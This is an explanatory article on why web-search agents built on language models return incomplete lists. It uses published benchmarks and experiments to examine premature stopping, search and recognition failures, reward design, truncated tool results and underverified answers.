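# Why web-search agents stop before they have found every result

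## Finding one answer and finding every answer

A search agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that can issue search queries, read the results, and decide whether to search again or answer. People give search agents questions of fact, topics to write up, and requests for lists, such as every clinical trial of a certain type of vaccine. When asked for a list, agents often reply with the few items that their first searches returned, although more searching would have found others. Users can easily overlook this because every item may be correct and the reply reads like a finished answer.

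### How a search agent works

A language model on its own only writes text, so a surrounding program connects it to the web. The program scans the model's output for tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that name a tool and give its inputs. It then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's options to searching the web, fetching a page, or stopping.

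1. The model reads the request and writes a search query.
2. The search engine returns a short ranked list of results. Each result has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page.
3. The model reads the snippets. If one looks useful, the model can fetch the page and read its full text.
4. The model either writes another query, in the light of everything it has read so far, or writes its answer.

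Most systems return a short ranked list. A query returns up to ten results in *Neos* (2026), an agent that works with text and images, and ten by default in *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a test of long searches. The default is five in *Web Search*, the developer documentation of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one interface. Agents also open very few of the pages listed. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 questions, each with a single hard-to-find answer. Depending on the agent, the median run included 14 to 33 searches but only one to three opened pages. Most of what these agents learned therefore came from snippets.

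The decision to stop comes in step 4. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude models, defines a turn as one trip around the loop. Turns continue until the model produces a reply with no tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents* has the same rule. The model does not have to report that the search is complete or give a reason for ending it. When it writes an answer instead of another query, the program ends the loop. Nothing in this basic loop compares the answer with the request, so an agent that has found two items out of ten stops in the same way as one that has found all ten.

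Stopping at the first answer works well for many questions. Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a run in which a second search would have added nothing. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, Claude sends one query, gets back a Wikipedia article, states the date and place of birth, and ends its turn.

That run is a single-pass search, meaning that the model sends one query or one batch of queries and then answers, without choosing any later query based on what is still missing. Even a large batch counts as a single pass, because the model fixed all of its queries before it saw any results. Some products allow only single-pass search. OpenRouter's older search plugin, now deprecated, always searched exactly once per request, while its replacement lets the model decide whether to search and how many times. OpenAI's *Web search* similarly distinguishes between models that answer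 from the top results of one search and "agentic" search, in which the model looks at the results and decides whether to continue. But an agent that could search thirty times and answers after its first query has also done a single-pass search.

An agent's search budget is the most searching it may do, which developers count in turns, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money. Anthropic lets developers cap both the number of turns and the spending, and sets no limit on either by default. In the November 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Web Search*, each search uses one step of a budget that defaults to 30. Liu and colleagues allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. A run can also end because the accumulated text no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. One of their agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave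 no answer in 38.0% of its runs, mainly for this reason. Agents also often stop far short of their budget. The most accurate agent in the same experiment, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question.

### Three kinds of request

How much an agent needs to search depends on what the user has asked for. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for large lists, separates three kinds of request by what makes each hard for a person. A hidden fact is hard to find, and a report is hard to write well. A complete list is mostly tedious, because a person could compile it, "but the sheer volume is overwhelming".

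*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a list of every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with a few details about each. There are nine, and an agent could find any one of them with a single query, but the answer is wrong if it leaves out even one, such as Aero K, or invents a tenth.

When a question asks for a single hidden fact, it is sensible for an agent to stop soon after finding a good match. Suppose the question describes a person through five clues. Finding someone who fits all five may take dozens of searches, but the agent then has good reason to stop, because the wording implies that only one such person exists. The runs that Liu and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. In correct runs, the agents gathered their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards, while in incorrect runs they went on for much longer without recovering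 what they had missed. Across the six agents, more searching did not go with better answers. The least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, had the highest median number of searches, at 33.

When the answer is a list of airlines, finding that Aero K belongs on it does not show how many others do. To know that the list is complete, the agent needs grounds for believing that the pages it has not read contain no further items. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that mostly have lists as answers, describes this as the difference between "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist", and notes that the web gives no signal when a search is complete.

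Sometimes an agent can work out from the request how many results there are. Wong and colleagues include a question about admission requirements at the Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight in Australia. Each group has eight members, so an agent with fifteen rows in its table can tell that one is missing. In their other examples, the total is unknown. When a job seeker wants all vacancies that match a certain role, location and level of experience, neither the job seeker nor the agent knows how many there are.

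No single search result completes a report either, but a report tolerates omissions better than a list of nine airlines, which is incomplete if one is missing. Wong and colleagues note that people judge reports by qualities such as logic, depth and insight. Two good reports on the same subject can draw on different sources, and a reader may never miss the ones either left out.

### Who needs complete lists

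Medicine has the oldest and most explicit demand for completeness. Systematic reviewers collect all the studies on a medical question and, where possible, pool their results. Cochrane, an international network that sets standards for such reviews, tells its reviewers to search as extensively as possible. One reason is publication bias. Studies with striking results are published more readily than others, so the studies that are easy to find are an unrepresentative sample. *The art and science of study identification*, a comparison of two systematic reviews, says that missing studies can make a review less useful and reduce its statistical power to detect a real effect, and may also bias its result.

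Incomplete searches do not always have these consequences. In the two reviews that the comparison examined, the missing studies would probably not have changed the results. *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018) repeated the searches of 60 randomly selected Cochrane reviews with 14 shortened methods and reached the conclusion stated in its title. However, the shortened methods were still thorough by a search agent's standards. They searched various combinations of three large medical databases, and some also checked the studies' reference lists, whereas an agent may read only the first ten results of a web query.

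Pooling softens the effect of an omission, since one missing study often moves an average only a little. Lawyers and investors don't average their results, so a single omission can matter more. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a request to search 50 case files for every instance where a judge cited a particular section about a liability cap. The other side may build its argument on the one passage the list leaves out. Another of their examples asks for all semiconductor companies below a certain price-to-earnings ratio and with a presence in Southeast Asia. An investor who works from an incomplete list will never consider the missing company, whatever its merits.

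### Recall, precision and F1

To score an agent's answer, a grader needs a reference list of the correct items. Let $S$ be the set of items in the answer, $G$ the reference list, and $|S \cap G|$ the number of items in both. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer that is correct. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference list that the answer contains.

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

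Wrong items lower precision and missing items lower recall. (Medical researchers usually call recall "sensitivity", and Cochrane's standards ask reviewers to maximize it while keeping precision reasonable.) Gupta and colleagues combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S|+|G|}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, so F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If the reference list has one item and the agent submits one item, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 when the answer is right and all 0 when it is wrong. Tests with single answers therefore cannot show whether an agent that finds one correct answer would find all of them when there are several.

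OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*, a results page that compares search engines and search budgets on the questions of Gupta and colleagues, includes a run that illustrates these measures. The agent had to find the universities that were in the world top 20, the United States top 10 and the world top 10 for arts and humanities in the 2021 rankings from the firm QS. The reference list contains Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, but the agent gave only Harvard and Yale.

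Both names are correct, so precision is 2/2, or 1. The answer contains two of the five correct names, so recall is 2/5, or 0.4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.57, whereas the ordinary average is 0.7. The table compares this answer with three others the agent might have given.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Yale (the agent's answer) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Harvard, Yale and one more correct name | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
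| All five correct names and no others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty names that include all five | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last row shows how easily an agent could have reached perfect recall. All five universities must be in the world top 20, so it could have copied out that ranking and ignored the other two conditions. That answer would have a lower F1 score than the agent's two names. OpenRouter's own grading is stricter than F1. An answer passes only if it contains every expected item and no extras, so the run scored zero, as it would have with no correct names.

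The agent had to consult three rankings, but according to OpenRouter it never made a distinct query for one of them, the top 10 for the United States. It could have caught the gap by comparing the request, which names all three rankings, with the queries it had already sent. The agent limited its reply to "the QS 2021 lists I could verify", which hints at the problem. OpenRouter trimmed the run for publication and left out the search budget, so it is unclear whether the agent ran out of turns before it got to the third ranking or answered with turns to spare.

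## Stopping too early and other ways of missing results

The agent that named only Harvard and Yale, out of five universities, may have run out of turns or chosen to stop. A larger budget would have helped only in the first case. The agent may also have had the other three universities in its search results and failed to use them, in which case more searching would do little.

### A test for premature stopping

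An agent stops too early if it ends the search by choice, has budget left, and would have found more valid items by using that budget. The answer alone doesn't show whether the agent would have found more. A developer can test this by restarting the agent from where it stopped, telling it to continue, and counting the new valid items. Agents vary from run to run, so a single restart gives only a rough estimate.

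Whether a stop is premature under this test depends on what was left to find, not on whether the agent had good grounds for stopping. Suppose an agent's first query about Korean low-cost airlines happens to return a page that lists all nine. If the agent copies the list and stops, it has not stopped prematurely, even though it never checked that the list was complete.

If a turn limit cuts an agent off after thirty searches with half the items still missing, the agent has not stopped prematurely, because it did not choose to stop. More searching might well have found the missing items. The limit may have been too low, or the agent may have wasted turns on repeated queries. It also matters whether the developer counts turns or queries. An agent that sends one query in each of its five turns, when it could send several, uses up its turns with much less searching than they allowed.

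It is harder to judge an agent that stops because its latest queries returned nothing new. If there is nothing more to find, it is right to stop. Otherwise, whether it stopped prematurely depends on what it would have done next. If it would have kept rewording the same query and found nothing, the fault is in its queries. If it would have searched in Korean or looked for an official register of airlines when prompted to continue, it stopped prematurely. The comparison has to be with the same agent continuing, because an ideal searcher with the same budget could improve almost any incomplete list. Nearly every omission would then count as premature stopping, and the term would no longer distinguish one cause from another.

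If a user asks for a few examples of low-cost airlines, an agent that names three has completed the task, even though it has budget left and could find more. The term "stopping too early" is therefore useful only for recall-oriented tasks, where an answer must include all, or nearly all, of the matching items.

Agents also sometimes keep searching after they have found the answer. *KARL* (2026), which presents a search agent trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), describes a run in which the agent had the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. In another run, the agent gave up after 13 queries without giving an answer.

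### Satisficing and "satisfaction of search"

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This is often sensible, since someone who needs a working umbrella has little reason to compare every umbrella on sale. An agent that decides when to stop this way stops prematurely only if the user wanted more than it found and further searching would have found it.

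*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents on websites that steer their choices, includes a clear case of satisficing when the user wanted the best product. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 50 runs on a set of hard tasks. In each of those runs, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the request but was worse than another further down. Stopping after a few acceptable options works when the first results are a fair sample of the rest, but they are not a fair sample when the seller decides the order. When the user asks for a list, satisficing fails even if the ranking is fair. Harvard and Yale were each a good enough answer to "which university qualifies?", but the user had asked for all the universities that qualified.

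Radiologists have known of a similar problem since the 1960s. After finding one abnormality in an image, a radiologist is more likely to miss a second, even one that radiologists usually detect when it appears alone. The problem was named "satisfaction of search" because researchers assumed that radiologists felt satisfied after the first find and stopped looking. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a 2021 review, nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. When researchers did, they found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one.

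*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes at least two other explanations. The first find may lead radiologists to look for more of the same kind and overlook anything different, or it may take up attention that they need for the rest of the image. But Hollingworth and colleagues also found new evidence for the original explanation. They asked 60 people without medical training, and a smaller group of radiologists, to find up to two faint faces hidden in pictures of forests, at an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both groups missed the harder face more often when the picture also contained an easy one. The effect was largest in people who stopped soonest after finding the easy face.

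Radiologists could argue about this for decades because the same miss can have several causes, and a list of misses does not show which one was responsible. Search agents are easier to study because their logs record every query and result. Unlike a radiologist, who always has the image containing the abnormality, an agent can also miss an item because it never received the page that mentions it.

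### Three places to lose an item

For a valid item to reach the user, some search has to return it, the agent has to recognize it as valid, and the agent has to keep it in the answer. As before, $G$ is the reference list. Let $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ be the items on it that the agent's searches returned, that it recognized, and that it kept. Recall is then the product of three shares:

$$R = \frac{|G_1|}{|G|} \times \frac{|G_2|}{|G_1|} \times \frac{|G_3|}{|G_2|}$$

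(The formula leaves out items that the agent knows from its training and lists without any search.)

In practice, an item counts as returned if it appears anywhere in the search results, even if the agent ignores it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which the right answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The results included three of the four pages that supported this answer, but the agent opened parts of a different page, a list of the largest mosques, and answered "Faisal Mosque". The search had succeeded, but the agent didn't recognize what it had found. An agent can also recognize an item but leave it out, for example because it lost track of the item over a long run or chose to mention only the best-known items.

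In this invented example, four agents look for the same 40 items and each reports 12 of them, so each has a recall of 0.30.

| Agent | Returned | Recognized | Kept | Recall | Recall if searches had returned all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 40 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B | 36 of 40 | 12 of 36 | 12 of 12 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | 36 of 40 | 30 of 36 | 12 of 30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
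| D | 24 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 12 of 16 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that each agent would continue to recognize and keep items at the same rate. Under that assumption, perfect searching would barely help B or C, since B overlooks two-thirds of what it receives and C leaves out most of what it recognizes. More searching could completely solve only A's problem, but the table does not show whether A stopped too early. A may have sent one query and quit, or sent forty versions of the same query until its budget ran out.

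Stopping early mainly lowers the share of items returned. It can also lower the share recognized if the agent stops before opening a page that would have shown an item to be valid.

### What the logs of real searches show

Many benchmarks report recall without tracing why items are missing. In *TaxoBench* (2026), for instance, agents had to find the papers that experts had cited in surveys of a research field. The best of the older agents, built on OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of them. Three newer agents reached at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Any of the four agents in the table above could have scored this low or lower.

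*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced the papers that search agents missed. A language model drafted research questions from the finished papers of 207 computer science projects. The 184 researchers who had led these projects then checked and corrected the 894 questions and marked which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with each. Agents had to find those earlier papers in a collection of about 191,000, using a search tool that returned ten papers per query. One agent, built on GPT-4.1, first searched for the question as written. It then had five rounds in which it could send any number of further queries, and it could finish early by replying "DONE". Finally, it scored the papers it had collected, and Kim and colleagues checked its top 20.

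About half of the correct papers did not appear in any search result. The first search returned about two-thirds of those that did. The GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned 46% of the correct papers, and its top 20 contained about 41%. So roughly 54% were missed because no search returned them, and only about 5% were returned but left out of the top 20. This agent was therefore much more like A in the table than like B or C.

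Kim and colleagues also argue that agents drop many of the papers they find, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They took the correct papers that the search tool ranked in its top 100 for the original question, and found that the GPT-4.1 agent included only 57% of these in its own top 20, while a second agent, built on o3, included 48%. But each query showed the agents only ten papers, so they never saw many of the papers counted as dropped.

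Some agents discard correct results, and others drift away from the question. In one run, the o3 agent's first search returned two of the four correct papers, ranked first and fifth. The agent kept searching, making 22 calls in total, but found no other correct paper and left the first two out of its final ranking. In another run, the GPT-4.1 agent was asked how agents can learn from past experience. Its follow-up queries drifted toward transfer learning in general, and none of its six searches returned a correct paper, although three of the four were in the search tool's top 30 for the original question.

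The GPT-4.1 agent averaged 5.8 searches, about what it would make by sending one query per round until the rounds ran out. It therefore probably used most of its rounds, though it could have sent more queries in each. The o3 agent averaged 14.3 searches and page reads out of a limit of about 30, so it usually stopped on its own before reaching the limit.

The GPT-4.1 agent's first search found about 31% of all correct papers. Its later searches together added about 15 percentage points, or roughly three points each. More searches would probably have found a few more papers, with diminishing returns. In one run, though, a follow-up query found a correct paper that was outside the top 100 for the original question.

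Claude Fable 5.1 made more than twice as many searches as GPT-4.1 in the same five rounds. For the projects' central questions, it ranked 51% of the correct papers in its top 20, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1. Part of that difference may not come from the extra searches, because Fable 5.1 is a stronger model and its training data may have included the finished projects.

The way an agent writes its queries can completely change the balance between the three kinds of loss. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions that each described a single scientific paper. They recorded whether the right paper appeared in the search results and whether the agent then searched inside its text. In one condition they told the agent to use the whole question as its query, and in another it wrote short keyword queries.

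| What happened | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, and the paper never appeared | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, and the paper appeared but the agent did not look inside | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, although the agent looked inside | 44 | 66 |

With keywords, the right paper appeared far more often, but the agent usually passed over it. Some of these papers were far down a long list, because the agent could ask for up to 200 results at a time. But even among the 175 questions where the right paper first appeared in the top five results, there were 83 where the agent never looked inside it.

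Premature stopping cannot explain most of the 277 failures in which the agent passed over the right paper, because 167 of those runs hit a limit on turns or on the length of the accumulated text. The other 110 ended normally, but Li and Zhao did not measure how much budget the agent had left or whether it would have found the paper if it had continued.

In one test, the program forced the agent to look inside at least one paper after each search if the results included unread papers. The agent made 27.4% more searches inside papers but answered the same number of questions correctly, gaining 60 right answers and losing 60 others. Most of the extra effort went into the wrong papers. The 1,720 forced searches reached the right paper on only 22 questions.

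*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that, on single-answer questions, agents fail both at searching and at using what they find. Song and colleagues tested 25 models on 200 questions that take two to four steps to answer from Wikipedia. They logged the pages each model opened and checked whether it already knew any facts missing from those pages. Even among the top models, 21% to 46% of attempts failed because the model lacked the facts it needed. Models often answered wrongly even when they had the facts, and the best F1 score for using them was 56%. Song and colleagues mention models that "abandon search prematurely", but they don't count these cases separately from other failures to find the facts.

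Liu and Zhu divided the errors of their six agents in a similar way. For five of the six, 52% to 64% of errors came from runs in which no search returned a document sufficient to answer the question. Some of these runs ended before the agent could finish, and when Liu and Zhu excluded runs that gave no answer, the figure for Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 57% to 39%. Failed runs also tended to be longer, which suggests that poor queries caused more errors in this experiment than early stopping did.

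The most direct statement that agents stop early comes from *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of 302 research tasks whose answers contain 5.7 items on average. It describes agents as "invoking tools only a few times and stopping early", but doesn't report how often this happened or how many items the agents missed as a result. Its figures for agents that operate a web browser don't show especially short runs. These agents averaged 19 to 57 actions per task, depending on the model, although an action may be just a click.

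In *VeriWeb*, a model labelled the failed answers, and "incomplete result" made up 30% to 67% of all failure labels, depending on the agent. The label doesn't identify why an answer is incomplete. In one example, an agent mistook Andy Warhol's silkscreen *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn* for an oil painting and left out the highest-priced oil painting sold in 2022. That mistake could have made the answer incomplete even if the agent didn't stop early.

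A clearer example of short searches comes from product search, where an agent built on GPT-5-mini had two tools for finding products that matched Amazon shopping queries, one that matched keywords and one that matched meaning. It usually called each tool about once, took up to 20 results, and ranked them. When the surrounding program rejected repeated queries and prompted it to continue until it had made at least four calls, its average ranking score rose from 0.410 to 0.429, where 1 is perfect. When the program also rejected queries that were similar to earlier ones, the score was 0.431.

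So the agent had been stopping when it could still improve its results, although the gain was small. Some of the gain may have come from the greater variety of queries rather than the extra calls. The score is also higher when the best products come first, so it does not measure how many more suitable products the agent found.

### How much stopping can explain

Only the product-search test pushed its agent to continue after it had stopped, and it scored the ranking of the products without counting the suitable ones that were missing. The share of missing items due to premature stopping therefore can't be determined from these studies, but some of them do set an upper limit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4.1 agent's top 20 lacked 59% of the correct papers, and 54% of the correct papers had never appeared in its search results. Early stopping could therefore account for at most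 about nine-tenths of the missing papers. The true share is probably much smaller, because the agent seems to have used most of its rounds and its later searches added little. In Li and Zhao's keyword condition, early stopping can explain at most 110 (40%) of the 277 failures in which the agent passed over the right paper.

These limits may not apply to everyday requests for lists. Li and Zhao's questions each had one answer, and the papers in *ScholarCatalyst* were unusually hard to find by searching. Those papers were no more similar to the research questions than related papers that the researchers had rejected, so a better-worded query often did not help. By contrast, an agent could easily find an airline missing from a list with one more query about regional carriers. Premature stopping may well cause a larger share of the omissions in ordinary lists, but establishing this would require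 a restart experiment on such lists.

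## Why agents stop searching

Four explanations of why agents stop searching fit what researchers have seen. Training may have rewarded the agent for finding one right answer but never for finding the rest. The search tool may return incomplete results that look complete. The agent may overestimate how much it has established. Or it may search mainly to check what it already believes, and stop once it has done so. Several of these explanations can apply to the same agent, so the most useful experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed.

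### A reward for one right answer

Many search agents learn when to search through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, use a common method that compares five attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

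$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the five attempts. A positive advantage makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, including the decision to stop. A negative one makes it less likely.

In the simplest reward scheme, a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. An attempt that finds the answer after 2 searches earns the same as one that finds it after 20, so training favours neither. Training also never teaches the model to look for further answers, because each question has only one.

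Some developers also charge for searching, to save time and money. Suppose all five attempts are right and each search costs a small amount $c$, so that an attempt with $n_i$ searches earns $1 - c\,n_i$. Then

$$A_i = -\frac{n_i - \text{mean}(n)}{\text{std}(n)}$$

The charge $c$ cancels out. On questions that the model always gets right, only the number of searches distinguishes the attempts, so even a tiny charge can have a large effect.

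A model that learned to search this way could also stop at the first good match when asked for a list. A reward designed for lists would discourage this. Under F1, an answer with two of the nine Korean low-cost airlines earns 0.36 and an answer with all nine earns 1. An all-or-nothing reward would work less well, because if none of the five attempts names all nine airlines, they all score 0, and an attempt that found eight gets no more credit than one that found two. Jayadas and colleagues found a related problem with single answers. They trained a small model with three different rewards, and after the same amount of training, the all-or-nothing reward gave the worst results in every comparison, even when they graded the answers by the all-or-nothing standard.

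Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rewarding an agent only for its final answer makes it search more or less. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with such a reward, and it searched more and more as training went on. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about 50%.

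*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), which trains a team of models with one model in charge of searching, reports the opposite. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no search at all rose from 0.5% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Meanwhile, the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%. Runs without searches almost always finish, so training may have favored them because unfinished runs presumably earned no reward. The experiment did not separate the effect of the reward from that of other training choices.

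Fewer searches can also be an improvement. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trains a medical search agent. For questions it answered correctly, the agent's average number of tool calls fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on one test and from 40.03 to 37.12 on another, while its accuracy rose by about two points on each.

Penalizing searches has a more consistent effect. When Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for searching, the agent searched far less, its accuracy fell below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tests a rule that multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent used any tool, and describes the likely result as a "tool-shy" agent that searches too little when a question needs outside knowledge. It also reports that an agent trained without any signal about when tools are needed used them on nearly every question. Other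 developers have tried to avoid both extremes. *SearchArt* (2026) penalizes both runs that end too early and runs that go in circles, and *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a small bonus for up to 30 tool calls, but only if the answer earns credit.

These experiments show that the reward can change how much an agent searches. But they tested the agents on questions with single answers, so they don't show that training on such questions makes agents stop early on lists. Tang's result also fits this explanation poorly, because an agent that keeps searching after it has enough evidence might do well on a list. According to *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), few studies had examined whether rewarding the final answer teaches agents to search effectively.

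To test whether the training reward makes agents stop early, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same list questions, with the same search tool and budget. One copy would earn full reward for naming any valid item, and the other would earn the F1 score of its whole list. If the first copy stopped sooner, and found more items when restarted, the difference in reward would be the cause.

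### Results that look complete

Even a model with the right incentives may stop if its search results look complete. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace. Most of the search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. When a calendar search returns five events, a model sometimes assumes there are no others and answers from incomplete results. It could have narrowed the query and searched again, since each task allows 20 steps.

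Styles and Miller don't count these failures, but they say the cap now causes leading models to fail only occasionally. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks. They also found that the cap had made some tasks impossible. No agent could assign work to the person with the fewest tasks when it could see only five tasks at a time and couldn't list the staff. They raised the cap to 200, but only for the tool that returns tasks.

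In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the display affects agents by keeping the user's request the same and changing only what the search tool returned. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. An agent that cancels the one it sees, without looking further or asking, has treated a partial result as complete. The researchers ran 36 older agents on 16 such tasks, five times each, and ran three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) separately.

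| What the search returned | Older agents that acted (average) | Newest models that acted (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
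| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When a second record exists but nothing in the result hints at it, even the newest models act almost as often as when there is only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in this case without asking the user. If everything the agent can look up is the same in both situations, it must behave the same way in both until it asks its first question.

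The count of two is more informative because the agent could have opened the second record with one more call. Most older agents did so in fewer than half of their runs. Runs in which they opened it rarely ended in a cancellation or similar action, but about three-quarters of the other runs did. Most of these agents could report the count correctly when asked separately, so they had the information but didn't act on it. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one of these agents, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

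The newest models always followed up on a count, but they often ignored a limit that appeared only in the tool's description. This matches the failures in WorkBench, where the limit also appeared only in the description.

Many real tools return incomplete results without warning the agent. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. About two in five of the general-purpose tools that cap their results give no sign that more exist. The payment company Stripe, for example, flags incomplete lists of customers, but a tool that passes these lists to agents removes the flag. In a simulated shop, two customers shared a name and postal code, and the lookup returned the wrong one first. Thirteen older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

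Logs from coding agents show a similar pattern, with some complications. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When a response was too long, the program sent only the first part. The agents could ask for the rest, but none did. However, the logs come from a single deployment, and the first part may often have contained what the agents needed. *TurnCost* (2026) describes more persistent agents. When the program running the agent cut a tool's output and advised the agent how to narrow its query, the agent's next action did this 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the program only marked the cut. The advice was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

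The main weakness of this explanation is that a web search is never complete, and a capable model has presumably read this many times, so it can't mistake ten search results for the entire web the way it can mistake five events for a whole calendar. It can still make this kind of mistake with a single page, such as an article headed "Low-cost airlines in Korea" that lists only six of the nine. Warning a model about missing results would also be harder on the web, because a search engine can estimate how many pages match a query but not how many valid items remain to be found.

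A developer could test the explanation on lists by giving the same agent the same search results with and without a line saying that more results are available. The agent's training and knowledge would be identical in both cases, so if the line made it send more queries and find more valid items, the display must have been part of the reason it stopped.

### Misjudging what is enough

An agent that knows more results exist must still judge whether it needs them, or whether the evidence it has already supports its answer. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this judgement in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, using 215 questions from five existing benchmarks. Each question sets at least three separate conditions that the answer must meet.

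Ko and colleagues had a second language model read each run step by step and keep a table of every candidate answer and every condition. For each candidate, the model recorded whether the search results supported each condition, refuted it, or left it open, and whether the agent, in its written reasoning, treated the condition as met, rejected it, or never mentioned it. Ko and colleagues call an answer underverified if the agent gives it while the evidence for at least one condition is missing or contrary. Human reviewers checked a sample of these verdicts and found 93% accurate.

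Each of ten agents ended between 52.1% and 94.9% of its runs with an underverified answer. Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest rate and also the highest accuracy, 56.7%. Some of its underverified answers were still correct, so a test that scores only the final answer would not detect them.

Ko and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, which can occur together.

- In a bare assertion, the agent treats a condition as met without any evidence.
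- In an overlooked refutation, the search results contradict a condition and the agent doesn't notice.
- In stagnation, the last three steps add nothing, and the agent answers with a condition still open.
- In a premature exit, the agent answers without ever having dealt with one of the conditions.

The premature exit is the closest of these to stopping too early, but Ko and colleagues did not check whether more searching would have settled the neglected condition. The premature exit rate was 33% for Tongyi DeepResearch and 60% for a simpler agent built on gpt-oss-120b. Both agents averaged fewer than 50 of the 100 turns allowed, so they had room to continue.

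In one version of the gpt-oss-120b agent, Ko and colleagues then showed it an updated table of its progress after every step, listing the conditions that the evidence had settled and those still open. In another version, they only forced it to take more turns.

| Version of the gpt-oss-120b agent | Accuracy | Underverified answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.1% | 76.3% | 43.8 |
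| Forced to continue | 41.3% | 52.9% | 70.5 |
| Shown the table of conditions | 50.7% | 49.8% | 41.6 |

Forcing the agent to continue and using the table both produced better-supported answers, but only the table made the agent much more accurate, and it required no extra turns. When forced to continue, the agent mostly gathered more evidence for candidates it already had and considered fewer new ones per turn. About 27 extra turns raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. This is the closest test in these studies to restarting an agent after it has stopped, and it suggests that the agent needed a record of what was missing more than it needed time. With Tongyi DeepResearch, the table cut the average number of turns from 48.1 to 16.9 while raising accuracy by 2.2 points.

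On the real web, nobody knows exactly which facts an agent could have found. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the facts. Its benchmark, MPW-Bench, has 1,608 questions about made-up future events involving real people, teams and companies. Each question has a fixed set of facts that together determine the answer. For example, one question asks which of two football clubs got more playing time out of young players transferred between them. It has seven facts, and the last is that no other transfers qualify, which real websites seldom state so plainly.

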